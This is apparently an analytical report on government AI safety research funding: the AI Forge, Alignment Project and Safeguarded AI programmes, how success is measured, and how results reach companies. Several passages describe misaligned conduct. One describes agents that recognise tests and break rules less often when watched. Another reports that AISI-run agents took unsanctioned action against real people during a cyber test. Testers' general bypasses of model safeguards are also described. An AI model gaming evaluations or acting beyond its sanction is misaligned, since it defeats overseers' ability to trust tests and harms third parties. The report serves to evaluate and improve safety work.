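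DARPA told universities that it would share their responses to the request with forum members, who may include representatives of frontier AI companies. These companies can say whether an idea would work on their models. But they might also prefer projects that suit their own products, so it matters who sits on the Governing Council. GovSignals' description of the process does not name the council's members.

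A US defence department release, republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*, lists AI Forge at $40 million under an agreement with NSF, which gives some indication of the programme's overall size. The release gives neither the funding period nor each agency's share of the cost. The $40 million would pay for 26 projects at $1.5 million each, excluding computing costs.

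### Speed against stability

A three-year grant can outlast the models it was meant to study. If a team is funded to find out why a particular model deceives its users, the developer may have withdrawn that model by the third year, and its successors may deceive people in different ways or hardly at all. DARPA revises its list of challenges every six months because the research changes so fast.

Short awards discourage projects that need more time. A corrected version of the main theorem on prover-estimator debate appeared in July 2026, the year after the first preprint, so a 12-month grant might have ended before the error was fixed. A young mathematician who needs a job for three years may also turn down a one-year post and choose a safer problem in another field.

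The table compares three kinds of award using a rough calculation with invented figures. In this calculation, a new team needs three months to hire people and get access to models, and spends the last two months of its award applying for the next one. At the end of each year, there is a 30% chance that new models have made the team's research question pointless.

| Award | Average months paid for | Average useful months | Useful share |
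|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Three years, with no early end | 36 | 22.3 | 62% |
| Three years, but the funder stops pointless projects each year | 26.3 | 22.3 | 85% |

For the three-year awards, the useful months are 9 in the first year, 12 in the second if the question survives, and 10 in the third if it survives again:

9 + 0.7 × 12 + 0.49 × 10 = 22.3

The fixed three-year grant does slightly better than the one-year award here, but it would do worse if the chance of the research question becoming pointless rose above about 35% a year. A funder's choice between them should therefore depend on the subject. Work on the quirks of one model will probably go out of date faster than that 35% rate, while a theorem about when a weak judge can supervise a stronger system may be useful for decades.

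The grant with a yearly check looks by far the best, but it puts the risk on the researchers. They have only a 49% chance of reaching the third year, and some good researchers will not accept those odds. The funder also has to recognise which questions have become pointless. If it stops projects simply because their results are slow, it will lose the long theoretical work that the three-year grant was meant to protect.

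A funder could offer a notice period, with six months' pay after any decision to stop a project, so that the team has time to write up its results and find other work. This costs more than stopping at once, but it might persuade a theorist to take the job.

Another problem with AI Forge is that its list of challenges changes faster than its projects finish. A team that starts work three months after one edition appears will finish a year later, by which time DARPA should have published two more. The team can then apply again only if its idea fits a challenge on the current list. For a team working on provenance, for example, the list might no longer include a separate challenge on that subject.

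### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, DSIT and UK AISI both announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer, and a notice on UK AISI's list of research priorities repeated the plan that spring. By August, the project's website said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

UK AISI gave no reason in its notice, and we found none elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that the first round used up the money. UK AISI put the fund at over £27 million in both February and June, so it had announced no large new contribution in between. This does not explain why officials promised a second round. They may have expected more donations that never came, or the institute may have decided to use its money and staff for something else. Supporting another hundred shortlisted teams for a month each would have taken a lot of its researchers' time.

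No direct successor has appeared either. UK AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes and refers researchers to its grants page. In late May, that page listed only the Challenge Fund and the Systemic Safety Grants, which had closed to applications. The Challenge Fund is a poor substitute because its largest grant is £200,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum, and it accepts universities and non-profits but not companies. The £120 million that ministers promised the institute in October could pay for a new alignment fund, but it has many other uses.

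The gap is hardest on the 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded. They had spent a month developing their proposals with a sponsor and could reasonably have expected to try again within the year. Funded teams also have to plan without knowing when they can next apply. The Canadian projects may need new money as early as 2027 if CIFAR does not extend them.

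## How programmes define and measure success

CIFAR will need evidence that its four Canadian projects went well in their first year to decide whether to fund them for a second. A published paper or a good test result would help, but neither would show that any AI system in use had become safer. Funders' measures fall into five levels, which the table applies to an invented project, a training method that makes Alice's assistant ask before it acts on outdated instructions.

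| Level | What the funder looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Papers, patents, tools, trained people | The team publishes the method |
| Technical performance | Test results | The assistant asks in 90% of the test cases where it should |
| Demonstration | A working system in realistic conditions | 500 volunteers use the assistant for a month |
| Uptake | Use in deployed systems | A company builds the method into the assistant it sells |
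| Reduced harm | Fewer or less serious failures | Customers end up with fewer wrong bookings |

Funders like the lower levels because results arrive while the programme is still running, but success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next.

### Papers and people

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT set an output target in *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026), a plan to speed up science with AI. The ministry wants to double research productivity by 2030, which it measures by the country's share of the most-cited 1% of papers, from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.2%. The plan is not a safety programme, but a safety funder could use the same measure.

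Citations show whether other researchers are paying attention to a paper. But papers on already popular subjects tend to get more of them, and UK AISI chose research areas that it thinks safety researchers underrate. Some papers are also cited often because other teams keep correcting them.

Trained people may be a more lasting output, since researchers can move to new problems when an old method stops working. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) counts recruitment among the British institute's successes because it brought technical experts into government on lower salaries than companies pay. DARPA similarly hopes AI Forge will lead more people to move between universities, companies and government. Counting these people, however, doesn't show whether they work on the right problems.

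The Japanese AI Safety Institute's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), groups the year's main work under evaluation methods and guides, standards, international cooperation, and work with industry and society. A new testing guide is an output, and it becomes evidence of uptake only when a developer follows it. The AI Security Institute's headline figures for the Alignment Project, 60 projects and £27 million, describe inputs to the research, which come before any output.

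### Test scores

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts how often models succeed at cyber tasks of four grades of difficulty, from novice to expert, and at tasks such as a simplified form of copying themselves. The institute also found that recent open-weight models do about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A government needs these measures of danger, but they can't show whether a safety programme is working.

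Tests of safeguards come closer to measuring success. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that safeguards had improved, although the institute could still bypass them in every system it tested. Because companies build the safeguards, the institute can claim only part of the credit for the improvement.

A badly chosen score can reward the wrong behaviour. The South Korean programme for AI agents aims for human intervention in 10% of cases or fewer. Imagine two agents that each face 1,000 tasks, of which 100 will go wrong unless a person steps in:

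| | Tasks handed to a person | Failures prevented | Failures remaining | Meets the 10% target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 150 | 90 | 10 | No |
| Confident agent | 50 | 30 | 70 | Yes |

The confident agent meets the target with seven times as many failures. The intervention rate is still a reasonable measure of how much labour an agent saves, but the ministry would also need to set a limit on failures. South Korea's AI Safety Institute could help with this. According to its *AI Safety Assessment*, the institute develops separate indicators, standards and methods for different risks, and the risks it considers include models that get round human oversight.

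Even a well-chosen safety score may mostly reflect a model's general capability, as Ren and colleagues found for about half the benchmarks they studied.

### Technology readiness levels

South Korean funders often describe the result they want with a technology readiness level (TRL), a number from 1 to 9 that engineers use to describe how close a technology is to routine use. Roughly, the scale runs as follows:

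- levels 1 and 2: a scientific principle, then an idea for using it;
- levels 3 to 5: a proof of concept, then parts that work in the laboratory and in more realistic conditions;
- level 6: a prototype that works in conditions similar to real use;
- level 7: a prototype that works in the real setting;
- levels 8 and 9: a finished system, then one with a record of normal use.

The step from level 6 to level 7 matters most in the Korean calls. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *2026년도 공공연구성과 실증 시범사업 신규과제 공고* (2026) funds small demonstrations from level 6, and places demonstrations in a real environment at level 7 or above. Alice's assistant would be at level 6 if it handled simulated customer requests, and would reach level 7 once real people used it to book real tables.

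The agent programme aims for level 7 prototypes by the end of 2027, according to Money Today. The ministry will then choose one of the four projects for another year of funding, so each team must also outperform the other three.

A readiness level can also be an entry condition. In *2026년 AI 역기능 대응 기술 실증‧확산사업*, the ministry offers 2.7 billion won for a single project on detecting deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio). The winner must start from publicly funded technology already at level 6 or higher, make it run on users' own devices, try it in a real setting and work towards selling it. This is a sensible way to stop finished research from going unused.

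However, TRLs measure how mature a technology is, and a mature technology can be unsafe. The Korean breast ultrasound agent could reach level 7 by working in a real clinic and still miss tumours in a group of patients who rarely visit that clinic. A demonstration also provides little evidence about later versions of the system. If a company replaces the model behind an agent six months after the trial, the agent needs a new trial.

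The scale is poorly suited to theoretical work. A proof that no weak supervisor could check a certain kind of AI system might save a government from funding years of hopeless work, but it would never score above the lowest levels.

ARIA uses two measures for Safeguarded AI's applications. The first, which Ammann calls "scale", resembles a technology readiness level (TRL). It runs from toy examples to verified software that keeps working when engineers change it and attackers try to break it. The second, "scope", is the range of systems that the mathematics can describe, from simple programs to systems that depend on chance, physical processes and neural networks. A team that proves something about a toy version of a new kind of system has made progress in scope, which a funder looking only at readiness would miss.

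### Safeguarded AI's proof points

For ARIA, success in the narrow sense means "credible proof points" before the programme ends in late 2027. The funded teams must demonstrate AI-assisted verification on important systems, using tools the programme has built. Ammann also hopes for wider effects through three pathways.

Direct impact comes from the verified software, which users can compare with what they already have. One possible basis for comparison is the labour that verification takes. The engineers who verified seL4 managed roughly 340 lines of code per person per year. If three people verified 9,300 lines in an eight-week cycle, their rate would be about 20,000 lines per person per year, almost 60 times as fast. Some code is much harder to verify, so ARIA would have to choose programs of similar difficulty.

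Part of any gain would come from better AI models, which anyone can buy. ARIA could isolate the effect of the programme's tools by giving a second team the same models but not the tools. If that team reached 15,000 lines, the tools would account for a gain of only a third.

Ecosystem impact means that researchers, start-ups and AI companies build on the free tools after the programme. The number of outside projects that still depend on the tools in 2029 would be a better measure than downloads, because people download a lot of software that they never use. However, someone would have to do that count in 2029. Ammann expects the most important applications to appear after the programme ends, so a final review in 2027 would miss most of what ARIA hopes to achieve.

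Ammann uses "discursive impact" to mean a change in what people who work on AI safety, engineering, governance and standards believe is possible. She expects it to build slowly and to last. It is the easiest kind of impact to claim, because almost any conference talk might have changed somebody's mind. ARIA could measure it by asking members of standards committees, before and after a demonstration, what evidence they would require of an AI controller. It should also check that they haven't overgeneralised from the demonstration. A regulator who has seen a proof about a private network might start to expect one for a general chatbot, which nobody can supply.

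The word "credible" is the weak point of the narrow test. In cybersecurity, ARIA's independent attackers will provide some of the credibility. For other applications, ARIA could name the outside judges in advance and agree with them on what would count as failure.

### AI Forge and the speed of adoption

AI Forge is based on the claim that pre-competitive research will speed up the adoption of AI. DARPA presents this as a hypothesis, while NSF, its partner, calls it a "principle". "Hypothesis" is more accurate, because the programme has not yet tested the claim. The first application cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but results will take longer.

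Testing the hypothesis would require a comparison. DARPA could track proposals that narrowly won funding and those that narrowly lost, since the two groups should be similar in quality. Suppose that after two years, companies or agencies are using 8 of 20 winning ideas and 5 of 20 losing ones. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, even though it favours the hypothesis. DARPA would need to combine results from several funding rounds and keep in touch with the teams it had turned down.

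DARPA would also have to decide whose adoption counts. Agencies could adopt AI faster for many reasons, including cheaper models or a White House order, without using anything AI Forge had funded. To credit the research, DARPA has to trace particular methods to the systems that use them.

DARPA has a further aim that is easier to observe. In its June agenda, it says it will judge success partly by whether the programme creates a lasting partnership between government and industry, with shared tools, common standards and benchmarks that others can verify. Britain already has a shared tool in Inspect, AISI's free software for testing AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national safety institutes and independent evaluators use it. These outside users are testers, so whether a deployed system becomes safer still depends on what its developer does with the test results.

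### Surprise, vulnerabilities and harm

The British institute defines its mission in terms of surprise. It exists to "minimise the surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a notice for a research contract. That sounds impossible to measure, but information theory has a formula for it. If a forecaster gave an event a probability of *p*, the surprise when it happens is

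−log₂ *p*

An advance that the institute had considered 80% likely would score 0.3, and one it had considered 20% likely would score 2.3. The institute could publish forecasts every year and report its average score, including the scores for advances that did not happen. A low average would show that ministers were getting good warnings, though people would be safer only if ministers acted on them.

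In 2024-25, one priority of DSIT, the institute's parent department, was to ensure that technologies "are safely developed and deployed across the UK" (National Audit Office, 2025). To check this, an evaluator would first have to choose which accidents, crimes or failures to count.

Officials mostly report finding vulnerabilities. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of written answers, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan says that the AI Security Institute's testing has found a large number of them in AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at dozens. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan describes working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before many people use a system.

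Fixing a vulnerability in time probably prevents some harm. But the number of vulnerabilities found is hard to interpret on its own, because it rises both when testers get better and when models get worse. It would be more useful to know how many remain, and this can be estimated.

Two teams search the same model independently. The first finds 40 vulnerabilities and the second finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the vulnerabilities in the model, the total is 30/0.6, or about 50. The teams found 46 between them, so about four remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss the most obscure vulnerabilities.

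Searches turned up no published evaluation plan for the institute. In its general evaluation strategy, DSIT commits to making evaluation "integral" to its policy decisions, and the institute, with at least £240 million of public money, seems a good place to apply that strategy. A plan could start by measuring how many of the vulnerabilities it found were fixed by developers, how quickly, and how often attackers later found ones it had missed, without having to quantify the disasters avoided.

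### From test results to lower risk

A simple formula connects the levels:

relative risk reduction = share of deployments covered × chance that the method transfers × reduction where it works

Evidence of uptake helps estimate the first figure, demonstrations the second, and test results the third. The formula does not include the number of papers.

Say that companies use a new safety method in 20% of the AI agents they deploy. There is a 60% chance that the method works in real use as it did in the laboratory, and where it works it prevents 75% of the expected harm. The calculation is

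0.20 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.09

so the method reduces the total risk by 9% on average. In this simple version the method either transfers or it doesn't. If it does, the reduction is 15%, and otherwise nothing changes. A government that needs to be fairly sure of some improvement might prefer to fund several methods with different weaknesses.

Laboratory work could raise the average reduction in harm from 9% to at most 12%, and only by producing a method that prevented all the harm wherever it was used. Doubling the number of agents that use the existing method would raise the reduction to 18%. If half of the agents now covered would have had an equally good method without the public money, the programme accounts for only 4.5 percentage points of the current 9%.

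The estimates are also uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If coverage could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the chance of transfer from 40% to 80%, and the reduction from 50% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 2% to almost 22%.

The formula's biggest fault is that it counts every deployment as equally dangerous. For example, the 10 riskiest of 100 deployments might account for 80% of the expected harm, and the other 90 for 20%. The method covers 20 deployments in every case below, and the other two figures stay at 60% and 75%.

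| Which 20 deployments use the method | Share of expected harm covered | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A typical mixture, with 2 of the riskiest | 20% | 9% |
| None of the riskiest | 4.4% | 2% |
| All 10 of the riskiest, and 10 others | 82.2% | 37% |

A funder that reported only "20% of deployments" could not tell these cases apart. The middle case is quite likely, because careful companies will adopt a safety method sooner than reckless ones. The first figure in the formula should therefore be the share of expected harm covered, even if the funder has to guess it.

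The method may also be less likely to transfer to dangerous settings, where tasks are unusual and people may be trying to break the system. If the chance of transfer to the 10 riskiest deployments is 20% instead of 60%, the best case in the table falls from 37% to 13%.

### Three ways a measure can mislead

Researchers work towards whatever the funder measures. A team that needs a better score on a safety benchmark can train its model on similar questions, which may raise the score with little change in how the model behaves elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences warns that many current tests are brittle, easy to "train to" and highly correlated with one another.

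The correlation makes weak evidence look strong. If a team reports an average over *n* tests, and each pair of tests has a correlation of *r*, the average is about as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent tests. For ten tests with a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.2. The team has ten results and little more evidence than one test would give. A funder can defend itself by keeping some tests secret, as Chen and colleagues did with their automated researchers, and by choosing secret tests that differ from the public ones.

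The second problem is that a funder can mistake a model's ability to recognise tests for progress in safety. The agent in the earlier example breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks but in only 2% of tests, because it recognises 80% of the tests. If an older version broke them just as often in real tasks but recognised only 20% of tests, testers would have seen it break the rules in 8% of tests. The safety method would then seem to have removed 75% of the failures, the same figure as in the worked example above, even though the failure rate in real tasks had not changed.

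Testers can look for this by giving an agent pairs of tasks that differ only in how artificial they seem. In one version, the agent pays an invoice for a firm called "Example Ltd". In the other, the firm has a plausible name, years of correspondence and a few spelling mistakes. If the agent breaks the rules more often in the realistic version, its score on the artificial one is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. If there is no difference, the agent may have behaved honestly in both, or it may have recognised both as tests. Schmidt Sciences features a project on this subject, "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models". The name comes from the idea that people work differently when they know someone is watching.

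Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that most models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. When it announced the institute's trends report, the British government said that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year. If a 12-month AI Forge project began by choosing a hardest test task twice as long as models could then complete, ordinary models would catch up after eight months, or after four if the doubling time fell to four months.

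The team could then mistake general progress for the effect of its own method. New tasks solve that problem, but nobody can compare this year's score with last year's if the test has changed. Testers can keep some old tasks in each new edition to help compare scores between editions. But the longer they keep a task, the more likely a copy is to end up in some model's training data. Two of the projects that Schmidt Sciences features are about detecting or defining this contamination.

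### Whether early research should have targets

Because of these faults, people disagree about how much weight funders should give scores. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues for more benchmarking in American defence, because shared tasks and measures let officials "compare models, track progress, and expose performance gaps". Without a common test, each supplier can choose the one that makes its own system look best. A funder with no targets also has trouble stopping a weak project, because the team can always say it needs more time.

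Schmidt Sciences describes the science of trustworthy AI as "nascent". In its view, many demonstrations of unsafe behaviour are isolated, and remedies that work on one family of models often fail on another. It wants tests with construct validity (they measure the quality they are meant to measure) and predictive validity (their scores predict what happens in use). A target based on a test with neither would reward teams for the wrong work, possibly for years.

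Both positions support evaluations, and Schmidt Sciences also asks for clear standards on when a result justifies a real decision. They disagree about how far anyone can rely on the tests that exist now. That depends on the result. If an agent leaks passwords in a crude test, the fault is real and the developer should fix it, but passing the same test gives little reason to deploy the agent. Officials can therefore safely use today's benchmarks to reject systems, but not yet to approve them.

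For theoretical work, a funder can ask for a clear answer to a stated question and count "no" as a success, as in a milestone to prove or disprove a special case. It can also set numerical targets for the tests themselves, which doesn't require an agreed unit of alignment. For example, a team that designs a new benchmark could promise that its scores will predict the failure rates of five deployed agents to within a factor of two.

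Some funders instead revise their targets as they go. Hong Jin-bae, who heads the agency that manages the Korean agent programme, plans "moving target" management because the technology is changing so fast. Ammann says that ARIA will regularly reconsider what counts as ambitious. Both are right that a target set in 2024 may be trivial by 2026, but a struggling programme could change its target to match whatever it has already achieved. A funder could reduce that risk by publishing each change with its date and reason, and by reporting results against both the old and new targets.

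## How funded results reach the companies that build AI

Only the company that runs a commercial AI system can change it, so a university team can meet every target its funder sets without changing any of these systems. For a company to adopt the method that makes Alice's assistant ask before it acts on outdated instructions, someone there has to hear about it, repeat the result on the company's own model, and persuade colleagues that customers will put up with the extra questions. The company then has to use the method again when it trains its next model a few months later.

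Public research can reach companies in several ways:

| Route | What has to happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Free tools | Testers use the tool, and the company acts on the results | Many testers use Inspect |
| Joint testing | Officials find a weakness, the company fixes it, and someone checks the fix | OpenAI and Anthropic report several fixes |
| Joint development | An agency supplies expertise, and the company puts the result into its product | A nuclear safeguard runs on Claude |
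| Movement of staff | People who know the research take jobs where they can apply it | The British institute has hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Standards | A standards body turns a method into a requirement that companies follow | Work in progress |
| Government purchasing | An agency makes the method a condition of a contract | An aim of AI Forge |
| Legal duties | A law demands a result, and a regulator checks it | EU duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 |

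None of the tools or fixes in the table came from an academic grant. Government staff did the work, often together with a company.

### Inspect

Inspect is the British institute's free software for testing AI models. A researcher sets up a task with one or more steps and runs it on a model. The software produces a score and a detailed log, so another team can repeat the test or compare models. The institute released Inspect in May 2024. By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to it, according to AISI, and a companion collection called Inspect Evals offered over 200 ready-made tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* credits two outside organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, with helping to build the collection.

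Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave up its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect. Apollo found that Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure containers for AI agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also warns that a general tool can be more complex than one built for a single team, and that Apollo would have less say over its design. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, written by the maintainers of the test collection, names the American CAISI as a user.

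Most of these users are testers, so a developer still has to act on the results. Inspect makes that easier, because the developer can rerun the test and see in the log where the model went wrong.

Besides the software, testers need a safe place to run untrusted code and enough computing power for large models. In June 2026, AISI published its methods for providing both as an "Engineering Playbook", so that new testing teams don't have to work them out themselves.

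### Joint testing and the fixes that followed

The British and American institutes have tested companies' models under voluntary agreements since at least 2024. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, planned from the start to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes an early joint test by the two countries. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of what they had changed because of such work.

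The quickest fix was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI's testers found two new weaknesses that, in some circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. The testers first thought nobody could exploit the weaknesses, but then found a way that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

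The British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. Its testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its policies, and how it trained the classifiers that flag harmful content. The institute then tested the strengthened safeguards.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the classifiers that guard Claude. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some weaknesses one by one, but redesigned the safeguards to deal with a whole class of weakness after the testers found a general way to evade detection. A redesign is usually more useful than a patch, because attackers can often get round a patch by varying their method.

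Most of the evidence for these fixes comes from the companies. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' accounts for the details. NIST also points to those accounts, and credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". The most specific judgement from a government body appears in OpenAI's account, which reports AISI's view that OpenAI had substantially strengthened its safeguards by the end of the collaboration, and that anyone developing a general way round them would probably have set off enough warnings to be banned.

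A published retest would be better evidence, as a 2026 case shows. The institute's testers developed a general way round GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so it could not confirm that the update worked.

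The government institutes' own staff did all of this evaluation. Most of it dealt with people who misuse AI, so it is weak evidence about systems that learn the wrong goals. The British AI Security Institute's newer work is closer to the subject of the grant programmes. In July 2026 it published early lessons from testing the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally.

A voluntary agreement also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a stronger CAISI and for the US government to lead testing of the most advanced systems. A law to that effect could make the testing permanent. It would be more convincing if it also required companies to let the testers check each fix.

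The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic to build a classifier that helps to detect nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier already runs on conversations with Claude and that early data suggest it works well. The agency contributed its knowledge of the subject and the company its technical skill, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. Anthropic had helped to build the classifier, so nobody had to persuade the company to adopt it. Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

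### Staff, standards, contracts and law

Companies can adopt a method more easily by working with people who know it than by reading a paper, because those people also know which details matter. The British institute, UK AISI, says it has hired over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These hires bring knowledge of the companies into government, but for a funded method to reach a product this way, researchers have to join a company or work with people already there.

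Debate is the best example of such collaboration. Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on the theory with Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, and also took part in Google DeepMind's experiment. The experiment applied debate to a capable company model but did not put it into a product.

Standards could reach companies that never talk to the researchers. The British and American institutes are working on best practice for measuring AI models, and in October 2026 the British institute set out which technical practices it thinks frontier companies most urgently need. Companies are also writing the details themselves. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and which plans to turn international standards into practical assessments. Companies know which assessments are workable, but they have a reason to prefer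 ones they will pass, so it would be a good sign if a founder's own model sometimes failed.

Government purchasing gives officials more direct power. One aim of AI Forge is to give the officials who certify and authorise AI systems evidence they can defend. For example, an agency could refuse to buy an AI agent unless the supplier can show what has changed since the last version. This works only if the agency is willing to turn down a system it wants. The supplier might also meet the condition in a government edition and leave the version it sells to everyone else unchanged.

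The EU's AI Act covers the public versions. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, test them against attack and reduce the risks they find. A better publicly funded test could raise the standard developers must meet without any change to the law's text. But regulators would have to know the research well enough to recognise when a company's methods were out of date. The law also lets companies choose how to reduce a risk, so a developer could use the new test and ignore the remedy its inventors proposed.

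### Access to the newest models

Researchers who want companies to adopt their methods need to show that the methods work on models like the companies' own. Academics often can't do this, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced its gift to the Alignment Project.

The 2025 accounts of joint testing give an idea of what good access looks like. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers unreleased prototypes of their safeguards, versions of their models with safeguards removed, and internal documents. OpenAI let the British institute read its monitoring models' reasoning, and Anthropic let both institutes see its classifiers' scores. Neither company's list includes a model's weights (its internal numbers). City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* had reported in July 2025 that the lack of weights and training data limited the British institute's tests.

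Grant-holders generally get much less access. The Alignment Project can offer cloud computing and API credits, which pay for sending questions to a company's model over the internet. An economist could use the credits to test how a model responds to different rules, but they would not normally let an engineer replace a signal inside the model to see whether it caused a decision. The engineer could do that with an open-weight model, which is enough for many questions, but would not know whether the finding held for the newest closed models.

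The British institute has priority access to leading models, so its experts who advise grant-holders might be able to run experiments for them, if the institute's agreements with the companies allow it.

AI Forge promises university researchers access to frontier-scale models and computing power, but DARPA's June agenda does not specify which models, or whether researchers will be able to examine their internals. So far the programme has produced research agendas, a forum and a first call for applications. There is no sign that any team has received this access.

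Companies have a good reason, besides protecting trade secrets, to be careful about sharing their models. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents run by the British institute took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened its security and says that more work remains. A university laboratory would probably find it harder to contain such a model. As a compromise, an academic could design the experiment, and the company's engineers could run it and return the results. An official from one of the institutes could observe, so that the academic would not have to rely on the company's word that it ran the experiment properly.

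### Company money and the choice of research

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services back the Alignment Project. Supporters of company funding expect it to bring computing power, access to models and a better chance that companies will use the results. An engineer whose employer helped pay for a project is more likely to hear about it and try its methods.

When the Alignment Project opened, City AM questioned whether a programme could rely on companies and stay independent of them. Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, had earlier warned that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the American institute. DIGIT questioned whether the backers were taking the project seriously, since £27 million is a "rounding error" next to spending on AI development. But even a small gift can buy influence in a small field, and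 OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about a dozen average projects.

The Alignment Project has some protection from its corporate backers' influence because it uses an independent final panel and the British institute wrote the research questions. OpenAI also joined after experts had reviewed the proposals, but Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were backers before anyone applied.

The weakest point is the rule that each funder in the coalition may review and score applications by its own criteria. The guidance for applicants does not explain how the coalition combines the scores, which could decide whether a proposal is funded. Suppose five funders, including an AI company, score a proposal to look for faults in that company's models. The company gives it 2 out of 10 and the other four give it 8. If the threshold were 7, the proposal would fail on the average score of 6.8 but pass on the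 median, or middle score, of 8. The coalition could use the median, bar companies from scoring research on their own products, and publish each funder's scores.

A company can influence which research is chosen without scoring proposals. One first-stage criterion is how a proposal meets the needs of industry or regulators. This is sensible if the aim is uptake, but it could count against research whose main finding might be that companies should stop doing something. Applicants may also avoid such research if they hope to get funding or model access from a company later.

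Seven expert advisers, most of them academics, guide the project's direction. One of them, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, which is not listed as a funder.

Companies have a larger formal role in AI Forge, although DARPA says none has paid for the research. Eight helped to agree on the original challenges, and companies belong to the forum through which DARPA will run the projects. Members can expect to share the resulting intellectual property, preferably through open-source licences, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. Open licences would make the results easier to adopt and let outsiders check the work. If members kept a result within the forum, the public would have paid for research that mainly benefited a few large companies.

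There is some evidence that company money has not kept the Alignment Project away from awkward subjects. The project helped to pay for the study by Baines and colleagues which showed that alignment midtraining, a technique companies use, is fragile. This is only one study, and an outside reviewer could run a better test by comparing each funder's scores for the 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out with its scores for the winners.

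## Whether public funding has reduced risk

Even when a funded method is used in a product, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the funding to judge whether the money made anyone safer. The AI programmes are too new to allow much of this comparison, so the best evidence comes from other fields: a DARPA programme that put verified software into drones and helicopters, studies of research grants in energy and medicine, and the US record of road deaths.

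### HACMS and its attackers

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether formal verification could protect vehicles from hackers. DARPA paid several teams to rebuild the vehicles' software and another team, led by the non-profit Draper Laboratory, to try to break into it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the main tests, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes the last one.

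| Test | What the attackers had | Time | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | The vehicles, documents and source code | Six weeks | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | Documents, source code and a wireless link | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Rebuilt quadcopter and helicopter | The same, plus full control of the computer partition that ran the camera | Six weeks | Could disable the camera software, but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight |
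| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick | One flight | Compromised some subsystems, but not safe flight |

In the first round, by contrast, the attackers connected to the quadcopter in mid-air, made it stop responding to its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They could also have crashed the helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, or sent it wherever they liked. By 2017, DARPA was confident enough to let them attack the helicopter while people were on board.

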